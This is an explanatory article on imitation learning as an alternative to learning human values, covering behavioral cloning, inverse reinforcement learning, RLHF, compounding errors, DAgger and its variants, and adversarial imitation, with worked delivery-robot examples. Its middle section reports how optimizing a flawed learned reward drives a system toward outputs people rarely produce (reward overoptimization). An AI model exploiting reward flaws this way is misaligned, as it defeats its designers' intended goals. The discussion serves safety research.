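# Imitation Learning as an Alternative to Learning Human Values

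## What does it mean to imitate people instead of learning what they value?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of what a person did in each situation, so nobody has to write down what counts as success. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that some researchers call this "learning from demonstration" or "apprenticeship learning". In the main alternative, value learning, the system infers what people want, usually as a numerical score, and then chooses actions that score well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as learning "how" an expert acts versus "why".

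Both approaches spare an engineer from writing the score by hand. A good score is hard to write, and a machine that maximizes a bad one may do so in ways the engineer never intended. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues argue in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that showing a robot the task is often easier and safer.

### A delivery robot and ten routes

Suppose a small robot carries parcels from a depot to a house across town, and a person steers it there ten times by remote control. At each corner the robot records its *state*, which consists of its location, what its camera shows and how much battery remains. The person's command at that corner, such as "turn left", is the *action*. If every delivery involves twenty corners, the *horizon*, or number of decisions in one run, is 20. The person is the *demonstrator*, who need not be good at the job. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in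 *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explicitly allow the demonstrator to follow any rule, even one that isn't optimal.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, written π(a | s). It can always choose the same action in a given situation, such as turning left at the bakery, or choose at random among several. A *reward* is a number given to each step, such as −1 for every minute and −100 for hitting a pedestrian, and its total over a run measures how well the delivery went. In the formal setting that Foster and colleagues study, the imitator never sees the reward, but the analyst uses it afterwards to grade the imitator against the demonstrator.

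At one corner near the depot, the robot can take a path through the park or stay on the main road. The park path takes two minutes longer but avoids a busy crossing. The person took the park path on seven of the ten runs and the road on the other three.

### Copying the routes

Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to imitate. It breaks the ten routes into 200 separate examples, each with a situation as the input and an action as the answer, and fits a policy to predict the answers:

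maximize over θ: Σᵢ ln π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The probability of the whole record is a product of many small probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is easier to compute with. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, flips the sign to get a loss of −ln π(a | s) for each example. The loss is zero if the policy assigned the demonstrated action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

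At the fork, the policy assigns probability p to the park. An untrained policy has p = 0.5, so each of the ten examples has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose p depends on a single adjustable number θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and θ starting at 0. The slope of the average loss with respect to θ is p − 0.7, which is −0.2 at the start. Training moves θ against the slope, so with a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.2, p rises to 0.55 and the average loss falls to 0.658. The steps shrink as p approaches 0.7, where the slope is zero and learning stops.

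| Probability of the park, p | Average loss | KL divergence from the person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1.0 | infinite | infinite |

So the policy reproduces the person's mix of choices, including the less common one, instead of always picking the more common option. The loss does not reach zero, because 0.611 of it comes from the person's own unpredictability at that corner, which no amount of training removes.

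What training can remove is the last column. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Roughly, it is the extra surprise, on average, of someone who expects q when events in fact follow p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Minimizing the KL divergence from demonstrator to learner, averaged over the demonstrated situations, is the same problem as maximizing the summed log-probability, as Osa and Ota (2026), in *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies*, set out. The loss therefore bottoms out when the policy equals the demonstrator's distribution. (With only ten runs, it bottoms out at the observed seven in ten. The person's real habit might be six in ten, and only more data would show it.)

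KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. By the measure cloning uses, a policy that always takes the park is infinitely far from the person, because it rules out something the person does. If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence is only 0.357. Cloning therefore pushes a policy to cover everything in the record, whereas methods that use the reverse direction tend to concentrate on the most common behavior. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) examines this difference.

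### Inferring what the routes were for

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same ten routes to infer a reward that would explain them. Suppose a route loses m points for each minute and c points for each busy crossing. One common version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose a route with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. A seven-to-three split in favor of the park then means that the park's reward is higher than the road's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. Since the park route takes two more minutes but has one fewer busy crossing, c − 2m ≈ 0.85.

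That is one equation with two unknowns. It fits a person who loses 1 point a minute and 2.85 points a crossing, and also a person who is indifferent to time and loses 0.85 points a crossing. Nobody could tell the two apart at this fork. But if the robot is sent to a district where avoiding one crossing takes ten extra minutes, the crossing scores higher under the first reward and the detour scores higher under the second.

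More corners supply more equations, which helps, but a shortage of data is not the only problem. Gammelli and colleagues call inferring a reward from behavior ill-posed, because many rewards can make the same behavior optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere is a candidate, since it makes every behavior optimal. Practical algorithms add a rule for choosing among the candidates. The maximum-entropy rule, for instance, picks the least committal one.

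Once the system has a reward, it still has to work out how to act on it. If it has a model of the world, such as a map, it can use a planner to search for the highest-scoring route. Otherwise, it can use reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, observes the scores and shifts its policy toward whatever scored well.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned a reward for each stretch of road from users' trips and then searched for the best route. Worldwide, it matched the driver's exact route on 49.6 percent of trips, compared with 42.8 percent for a hand-designed score based on travel time and penalties. The relative gain was 15.9 percent for cars and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers, though the two-wheeler figure comes from a smaller set of cities.

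People can also reveal what they want by judging instead of doing. Show someone two routes and ask which is better. The usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, says that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the unknown reward. If people prefer the park route seven times in ten, the gap between the rewards is again 0.85. Comparisons fix only such gaps, so adding 100 points to every route would change nothing.

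Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for training language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pretrained model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote, which is behavioral cloning with prompts as situations and answers as actions. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. One reason for going beyond the first stage is that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

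### What each route has to get right

A system that imitates people needs demonstrations that cover the situations it will face. Its training loss includes only the recorded situations, so at a corner the person never visited, its choice depends on how the network happens to generalize. A system that has learned what people value can do better there. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a robot that has learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can apply that preference at an unfamiliar intersection, where a memorized right turn is no use. Imitation also suffers from compounding error, because one wrong turn leads to unfamiliar streets and so to further wrong turns.

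The value learner needs a reward that is correct even for the outputs an optimizer will find, which may be ones that people rarely produce. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A system gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned reward mixes in an irrelevant feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This reward looks sound on ordinary output, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third hardly ever appears. But a system that maximizes it gives the third answer every time, and average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

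Experiments with language models show a milder version of the same pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, build on a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that as optimization moves a model away from its starting policy, true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence between the two, then stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain also depends on the amount of human data. It grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the ceiling on the gain rises by only about 41 percent. Their "true" reward came from a large model standing in for human judges, which makes the measurements clean but leaves out whatever is peculiar about real people.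 Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that a reward that departs even rarely from what the designers want can lead to very bad outcomes.

Copying is appealing because the cloning loss contains no score for a good delivery that training could inflate. In the example with three answers, a perfect copy of the system gives the bad answer 2 percent of the time, just as the original did, and further training does not raise that figure. Harder optimization makes a copier behave more like the demonstrator, whereas it can make a reward maximizer behave very differently.

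The protection has limits. The imitator still copies the 2 percent, along with the demonstrator's other faults, and the argument barely applies to situations outside the record. Whether it extends to very capable systems is still disputed. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends imitation in that dispute.

### Where the two routes run together

The line between imitating people and learning their values is less clear than the delivery robot example suggests. Gammelli and colleagues, like many textbook writers, classify inverse reinforcement learning as a type of imitation learning, and some methods learn a reward-like score only to copy better. In adversarial imitation, one network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's, and the learner trains to make that distinction harder. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*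 (2019) describes the "reward" in the best-known method of this kind as such a classifier. The score measures how human an action looks but doesn't explain why a person would choose it.

A score can also be useful for copying without being the true reward. Demonstrations cannot pin down the true reward, so *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) aims to learn a "shaping" version of it, which differs only by bonuses that cancel out over a run. For example, the robot could gain a point for every meter it gets closer to the house and lose one for every meter it retreats. Every completed delivery would then earn the same total bonus, whatever the route, so the ranking of routes would not change.

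People who train imitators also blur the distinction, because they often care more about good results than about likeness. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) takes reward as the goal even when demonstrations are the only data. In its extreme case, where each question has many possible answers and all of them are correct, matching how often the demonstrator gives each answer does not increase reward. The paper also argues that recovering the reward is harder than learning a good policy, so its focus on reward is not a reason to infer values first.

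A more useful test is whether training would still change the system once it behaves just like the demonstrator. In adversarial imitation, the classifier can then only guess which behavior is the demonstrator's, so its score gives no reason to change anything. A reward maximizer keeps changing if some other behavior scores higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback falls in between, since it maximizes a reward but usually subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the model that imitated people. Liu and colleagues present this penalty as a guard against exploiting flaws in the reward model. Google's route finder is harder to place because it infers a reward and plans with it, but its builders graded it on how often it picked the road a person had actually taken.

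## Why do small copying errors grow, and how far does expert correction help?

Suppose the delivery robot has learned its ten routes and takes a wrong turn one time in a hundred at the corners the person passed. If that rate held at every corner, the robot would average one wrong turn every five deliveries of twenty corners each. But a wrong turn leads it to unfamiliar corners, where the error rate could be anything up to 100 percent. Researchers use the term *covariate shift* for this gap between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead it into.

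### What one slip costs

Let e be the chance of a wrong action at each step while the robot is still on the demonstrator's path, and let H be the horizon. The chance of at least one slip by step t is 1 − (1 − e)^t, which is never more than te. In the worst case, a robot that has slipped never finds its way back, and every step from the slip onward counts as lost. The expected number of lost steps is then

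Σ [1 − (1 − e)^t], for t from 1 to H, which is at most e(1 + 2 + … + H) = eH(H + 1)/2

so the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. If the robot instead gets back on course immediately after each slip, every step loses e on average and the total is only eH. With e = 0.01, the two cases work out as follows.

| Horizon | Steps lost if the robot never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once |
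|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2 |

The loss grows almost quadratically while a slip is still unlikely. Going from 10 corners to 20 multiplies it by 3.7. The growth slows later because the loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind, in which the reward a cloned policy loses relative to the demonstrator grows with the square of the horizon H. Foster and colleagues write the bound as R·H·e, up to a constant factor, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and e is the policy's error rate. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals H and the bound becomes H²·e. Nobody can improve the bound in general, because Ross and Bagnell also found a three-state problem in which a policy with error rate e loses that much.

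### Counting errors by the run

The classical calculation shows how much reward is lost at a given error rate e, but not how small e will be after a given number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues analyzed every step from demonstrations to lost reward, and got a much better result for ordinary behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss.

They count errors per run instead of per step, and they assume that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ρ be the probability that, during a run controlled by the demonstrator, the learner would have chosen differently at least once. When the learner is in control, it meets the same situations the demonstrator would have met until their first disagreement, so the probability that it ever leaves the demonstrator's path is also ρ. A run that contains a disagreement can lose at most R, so the expected loss is at most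 R·ρ. This bound has no factor for the horizon and no term for the difference between the demonstrator's situations and the learner's own.

It remains to show that ρ is small. Minimizing the log loss amounts to estimating the probability of entire runs, and the error of that estimate shrinks with the number of runs, whatever their length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

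where J is expected total reward, π* the demonstrator, π̂ the clone, n the number of demonstrated runs and |Π| the number of policies the learner had to choose from. With a million candidate policies, a thousand runs and δ = 0.05, the clone loses at most 14 percent of R. That holds for runs of 20 steps and for runs of 20,000.

The ρH and eH² bounds are both correct, but eH² can be much looser. Suppose ρ is 0.1, so one run in ten goes wrong. If each bad run starts with a single slip, e is 0.1/H and eH² comes to 0.1H. If the learner is instead wrong at every step of the bad runs, e is 0.1 and the classical formula gives 0.1H². That is far too high, because nine runs in ten go perfectly and the tenth can lose no more than H, so the average loss is still at most 0.1H.

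The result has conditions, and some are demanding:

- The policy class Π must contain the demonstrator. A big enough network might satisfy this, but a network that cannot see what the person saw does not.
- The class must not grow with the horizon. One network that chooses at every step is fine. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H and the quadratic loss comes back.
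- The loss is independent of the horizon only if R is. If a delivery earns 1 point in total, longer routes do no harm. If every step can earn a point, the loss grows in proportion to H, which is still better than H².
- If the demonstrator acts at random, as the person at the fork did, the bound gains a term of about √(σ² ln|Π| / n). Here σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the outcome. It is small if the park and the road are about equally good. In the worst case it is as large as H², and the number of runs needed for a given accuracy then grows with the square of the horizon after all.

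Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the demonstrator always averaged 1. In Walker2d, the clone's loss hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew, the researchers suspect because longer runs contain more examples. The first condition held by design, since the demonstrators were neural networks and the clones had the same architecture, but it would hold less exactly if the demonstrator were a person.

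In two other tests, the loss rose with the horizon, slightly in a toy driving game and clearly in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the demonstrator, since longer bracket sequences require a more complicated policy, and a measure of the size of the network's weights grew with the horizon. This fits the theory, but the loss can still grow when longer tasks are also more complicated.

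### When actions are angles, or the learner is too simple

All of this depends on the learner usually choosing exactly the demonstrator's action. Suppose the robot steers by angle, and the person turns the wheel 3.00 degrees while the policy predicts 3.01. The prediction is very close but does not match, and almost no other prediction will match either. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can get within 1/n of a smooth demonstrator on average and still have an exact-match error of 100 percent. At that error (e = 1), the bounds for discrete actions guarantee nothing. Rounding angles to the nearest degree restores exact matches, but the rounding error can then compound.

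And it can compound exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of control problems that look harmless. The demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any nudge dies away quickly, whether the demonstrator is in control or nobody is. A learner can make its average error on the demonstrator's own states as small as some ε, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Once it acts by itself, though, its loss on at least one problem in the family is of order

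min(1.05^H · ε, a fixed ceiling)

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at a horizon of 100 and about 17,000 at a horizon of 200.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator's reactions stabilize its own world but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds but would copy the demonstrator poorly. Any smooth policy that copies well will amplify small deviations in one of the two worlds instead of damping them. This holds however the policy is learned from the demonstrations, including by inverse reinforcement learning or by methods that know the reward, as long as the learner cannot try actions in the world.

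The theorem covers only simple policies, meaning smooth ones that react to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails if any one of these restrictions is dropped, and they offer this as a reason why robots do better when they commit to several actions at a time. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only by watching the demonstrator can avoid exponential error growth. Errors compound only to a limited extent under plain cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator steadies the system.

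The other condition that often fails is that the learner can represent the demonstrator. A robot may lack a sensor, or a small network may have to imitate a large one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far the learner's distribution over whole runs is from the demonstrator's, using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and has a fixed maximum. If the best policy in the learner's class is at a squared distance of ε², cloning with log loss over H steps can still produce a policy at a squared distance of order ε²H. When ε² is 0.001, the squared distance can reach around 0.1 over 100 steps, and over 1,000 steps the learner's runs may have little in common with the demonstrator's.

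This happens because a loss summed over steps can be lowest for the wrong policy in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every loss of that form has this problem in the worst case, including those that interactive methods use. A different estimator avoids it in principle, but requires solving a min-max optimization problem that is impractical at scale. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for one simple class of models no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with the horizon. Extra computation can reduce the factor modestly, at least when there are only two possible actions.

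| Source | What it assumes | How the loss can grow with the horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | A given error rate e per step | As eH² |
| Foster and colleagues | A given number of runs; a class that contains a deterministic demonstrator and does not grow with H | Not at all if total reward has a fixed cap; in proportion to H if every step pays |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, unknown dynamics, a simple smooth policy | Exponentially, up to a ceiling |
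| Rohatgi and colleagues | A class that lacks the demonstrator | The squared distance can be about H times the best available |

These results are all correct, but they answer different questions, and the pessimistic ones describe worst cases. Walker2d has continuous actions, yet the performance of Foster and colleagues' clones did not collapse there as the runs got longer. An exponential lower bound is therefore a reason to check a robot's behavior on long runs before trusting it, but it poorly predicts what a typical robot will do.

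### Running the learner and asking for corrections

If the trouble is that the learner reaches situations nobody demonstrated, one remedy is to let it reach them and then ask the demonstrator what to do. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that gradually shift control from the demonstrator to the learner over several rounds of training. The method that became standard is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works like this:

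1. Clone the demonstrator from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the learner and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data.
5. Train again on the whole pool, and go back to step 2.

If the delivery robot turns the wrong way at the bakery and ends up in an alley, the person labels the alley "turn around". The label is only a training target, so the robot keeps driving down the alley during that run, but the next policy has an example of what to do there. In early rounds the demonstrator may share control, so that a bad first policy does not spend all its time off course. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes the policy in charge as βπ* + (1 − β)π̂, meaning that the demonstrator acts with probability β and the learner otherwise. The original DAgger lowers β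 over time.

Pooling the data keeps the learner from forgetting the fix for one mistake while it learns the fix for another. DAgger's guarantee also depends on pooling. Each round tests the current policy on states that policy reached, and retraining then picks the policy that would have done best on all the states so far. If some policy in the class does well on the whole pool, the average error over the rounds approaches that policy's error, so at least one round must produce a policy that makes few mistakes in the states it visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tried DAgger on a 3D racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planner as the expert, and it did better than earlier methods on both.

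The guarantee also depends on how much harm a mistake does. This is measured by a *recoverability* parameter μ, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs at rate e in the states it reaches itself, its total loss is at most μeH. Suppose e = 0.01 and H = 100. If the worst mistake is a wrong turn into a side street, which might lose two steps, μ is 2 and the bound is 2 steps. If a wrong turn can end in a canal and lose the rest of the delivery, μ is 100 and the bound is 100 steps, as bad as the one for cloning. In terms of data, Foster and colleagues give DAgger's loss as at most about μH · ln|Π| / n.

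When every step can earn a point and μ is about 1, this bound and Foster and colleagues' own bound for cloning are both of order H · ln|Π| / n. They also prove that no method, with or without corrections, can beat H/n across all policy classes, even in a world with two states and two actions where every slip is recoverable. By this measure, expert correction has no advantage over careful cloning as long as the policy class contains the demonstrator and the same network acts at every step.

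That conclusion is odd given how often DAgger helps in practice, and Foster and colleagues say the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain the benefit. They offer a few partial explanations. In one example, the demonstrator's first move follows a very complicated rule and the second move is easy. A cloner needs a huge number of demonstrations to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn from a handful of runs to correct it with the second. They call the example somewhat contrived, but similar situations seem common when robots handle real objects. The exact path of a person's hand toward a cup is hard to predict, but a robot that can adjust its grip when it reaches the cup hardly needs to match that path.

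### Is it the corrections, or just more labels?

DAgger adds labels in every round, so a DAgger policy usually has more training data than the clone it beats. A fair test gives both the same number of labels. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*. Their robot arm pushes objects aside until it can grasp a target, choosing each push from a set of 16, and it often blocks its own camera while pushing. The demonstrator is another policy, trained in simulation, which always has the position of every object. It succeeds in 96.7 percent of the 511 test scenes. The learner has only the camera's view, its memory and a plan worked out before the first push.

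| Number of labels | Learner trained only on states the demonstrator reached | Learner trained on states it reached itself |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% (pooled with the demonstrator's states) |

Every figure is an average over three training runs of equal length. Increasing the labels on the demonstrator's states from 26,373 to 111,555 raised success by 12 points. Keeping the number at 26,373 but changing which states were labeled raised it by 21 points. Most of DAgger's benefit came from the first round of corrections, which raised the clone's success rate from 66.7 to 87.1 percent. The next two rounds added about 2 points each, with margins of error that just include zero.

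This is strong evidence that, at least for this task, which states are labeled matters more than how many. It doesn't conflict with the theory of Foster and colleagues, because the learner cannot see what its own arm is hiding, so no policy available to it can match the demonstrator exactly. The comparison also favors DAgger in one respect. The demonstrator was a program that could label a hundred thousand states without tiring and give a probability for all 16 pushes each time, whereas a person tires and gives only one answer per state.

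### Who decides when to ask?

Original DAgger requires a label at every state the learner visits, which easily adds up to 10,000 labels in simulated tests. Wang and Kantor (2026) point out in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that when control keeps switching between a person and the policy, the robot oscillates and the person finds it hard to give sensible corrections. Most later variants are designed to request labels less often or at better moments.

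The simplest option is to let the person decide when to intervene. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watches the robot, takes the controls when it gets into an unsafe situation, and gives them back once it is safe. This feels natural, and Wang and Kantor note that methods of this type tend to do well in experiments. However, the person must pay constant attention, watching all the runs that go well in order to catch the ones that don't. Long takeovers also undo part of the benefit, because after a few seconds of human driving the robot is back in the kind of situation a person reaches, and the extra labels provide little information about the learner's own mistakes.

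Alternatively, the robot can ask the demonstrator for help. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) describes two early versions of this approach, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action will be close to the demonstrator's, and gives the demonstrator control when it predicts that it won't be. LazyDAgger uses a high threshold for calling the demonstrator and a low one for returning control to the robot, so that control doesn't switch repeatedly near a single cutoff. ThriftyDAgger trains several policies and asks for help when they disagree, with a threshold chosen to produce a target rate of requests. It also estimates how safe the situation is. The demonstrator no longer has to watch everything, but must be ready to take over a moving robot at short notice.

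Disagreement between policies is also a doubtful signal. Policies trained on the person's mixed choices at the fork by the park may never stop disagreeing there. A robot that treats disagreement as ignorance will then keep asking what to do at the fork, even when it has nothing left to learn about it.

Lemmel and colleagues base the decision on the demonstrator's usual states instead. Before training starts, they compute a tube around the states the demonstrator tends to pass through at each moment of a run. The learner may act freely inside the tube, and the demonstrator takes over when the learner strays too far outside it. In simulated balancing and walking tasks, this required fewer handovers than LazyDAgger. But if the tube is too narrow, the learner never gets to act and the method turns back into cloning, and if it is too wide, the corrections stop before the learner is any good.

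Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, avoid handovers. In their method, CRSAIL, the learner finishes its run, and then the expert labels only the states that are far from those already labeled, as measured by the distance to the fifth-nearest labeled state. To set the cutoff, they run the first clone, rank the distances for all the states it visits, and choose the value that a fraction α of them exceed. This uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that derives thresholds from ranked past scores. They recommend α between 0.9 and 0.95, so at first the expert labels nearly every state. As labels accumulate around the states the learner usually visits, fewer states exceed the fixed cutoff and the expert has fewer to label.

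The table gives the total number of labels each method asked for in three simulated tasks, as a share of what DAgger asked for.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing a cylinder to a target | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping on one leg | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

EnsembleDAgger also relies on disagreement between policies, but it checks the learner's action against the demonstrator's as well. Asking fewer questions is useful only if the learner still learns. CRSAIL reached the demonstrator's level in all 25 runs of the pushing task, whereas ThriftyDAgger did so in 17. Hopping was harder for CRSAIL because the demonstrator itself usually falls after a few hops. The labeled states therefore include many falls, so a familiar state may still be unsafe.

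A conformal method would usually guarantee that the robot asks about at most a fraction α of new states. Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat this guarantee as an idealization. It requires future states to resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, but training is meant to change which states the learner visits. Their demonstrators were also trained policies rather than people, so the experiments did not include experts who answer late or lose track of what the robot was doing.

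### Shaking the demonstrator's hand

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) is another way to get examples of recovery. It adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands, so the demonstrator has to correct small errors. For example, the person steers straight, the system nudges the robot a little to the left, and the person steers back. The system records the state after the nudge and the command the person intended, so the learner gets examples of small errors and their corrections without ever controlling the robot. The results of Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this should help because the noise spreads demonstrations around the usual path.

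The noise added to the demonstrator's actions has to resemble the mistakes the learner will make. With too little noise, the demonstrations don't cover the learner's errors, and with too much, they show how to recover from errors it will never make. DART estimates the shape of the noise by comparing the learner's actions with the demonstrator's, but someone still has to guess how large the trained learner's errors will be, and a wrong guess means collecting demonstrations again. The demonstrator also has to do careful work while the noise disturbs the machine's movements.

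Wang and Kantor let the person give corrections without added noise, as in HG-DAgger. Afterwards, they use the spread of the policy's own predicted actions to estimate how it is likely to stray, and they generate extra examples around each recorded correction, with actions that lead back to it. In simulation, with a planning program in the person's place, the resulting policies performed better than those trained on corrections alone and matched the performance of the best noise level found in a search over many levels.

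### When a label is wrong for the situation

A demonstrator who is excellent at the task can still give poor labels, because labeling someone else's run is a different job from doing the task. The most obvious difficulty is timing. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and the person reacts half a second late, five states in a row get a label meant for an earlier state. Kobayashi (2026) observes in *CubeDAgger* that such delays hardly matter when a robot is moving blocks on a table but can make it fail when it has to keep its balance, and that a sudden switch of control can also knock it off balance. CubeDAgger therefore blends the person's command with the outputs of several policies to keep the motion smooth. Using this method, a person taught a four-legged robot to scoop up balls with a net in 30 minutes of interaction.

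Labeling after the run, as CRSAIL does, relieves the expert of time pressure but can leave out context. A single camera image of a street corner doesn't show how fast the robot was going or whether it had already circled the block. In their retrieval task, Boyalakuntla and colleagues avoided this problem by updating the demonstrator's memory along the learner's run, so each label took account of what had just happened. Someone labeling shuffled images has no such memory. Another problem occurs when the demonstrator knows things the learner doesn't. "Push left" may be the right answer only because of an object the learner cannot see, and the learner then gets different labels for situations that look identical to it.

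Demonstrators also tend to choose labels that suit their own level of skill. A person who could steer straight through a narrow gap might label that as the right action, even though a robot that still wobbles would do better to go around.

Finally, an ordinary label doesn't show how much an error matters. In DAgger's training loss, taking the road where the label was "park" counts the same as driving into the canal where the label was "stop". In a variant called AggreVaTe, the demonstrator estimates how much worse each possible action would be. Foster and colleagues prove that this can reduce the number of runs needed by an arbitrarily large factor, but only when the learner is acting for itself. The same information about recorded demonstrations may not help at all. These estimates may be easy to compute for a simulated demonstrator, but a person would have to put a number on every wrong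 turn at every corner.

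## Can a learner match whole patterns of behavior instead of single actions?

DAgger and similar methods need a demonstrator who can answer questions, but often only recorded runs are available. The learner can still practice and compare the situations it gets into with those in the recordings. If the delivery robot spends a third of its time in alleys and the person never entered one, the comparison reveals a problem without anyone having to say what the robot should have done there.

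### Where a policy spends its time

The comparison uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action over a run:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, the hundredth step counts for about 37 percent as much as the first. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of ρ add up to 1, so ρ is a probability distribution.

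Suppose a learner has a 0.02 chance of leaving the demonstrator's course at each step and never returns once it has left. It is still on course at step t with probability 0.98ᵗ, so the share of discounted time it spends on course is

(1 − 0.99) · Σ (0.99 · 0.98)ᵗ = 0.01 / (1 − 0.9702) = 0.336

The learner is therefore off course for about 66 percent of discounted time, although it errs on only 2 percent of its actions while on course.

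| | Demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| On course, right action | 100% | 32.9% |
| On course, wrong action | 0% | 0.7% |
| Off course | 0% | 66.4% |

Action accuracy on the demonstrator's states covers only the first two rows. The third row, where most of the damage is, appears only in the occupancy measure.

Working with occupancy measures instead of policies loses no information. Dividing each entry by the total for its situation gives back the policy, so no two policies share an occupancy measure. Expected reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a), up to a constant factor, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator for any reward function.

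### A policy against a classifier

Nobody can tabulate an occupancy measure over camera images. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a classifier to detect the difference instead. Their method, GAIL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The classifier, or *discriminator*, outputs D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner and not the demonstrator. Each round of training has four steps:

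1. Run the current policy and record the pairs it produces.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the learner's pairs and lower it on the demonstrator's.
3. Treat ln D(s, a) as the cost of a step, and add up the costs that follow each action.
4. Shift the policy toward actions with a lower total cost, but only a little at a time, because the estimates are noisy.

The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

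min over π, max over D: E_π[ln D(s, a)] + E_demo[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λ · Ent(π)

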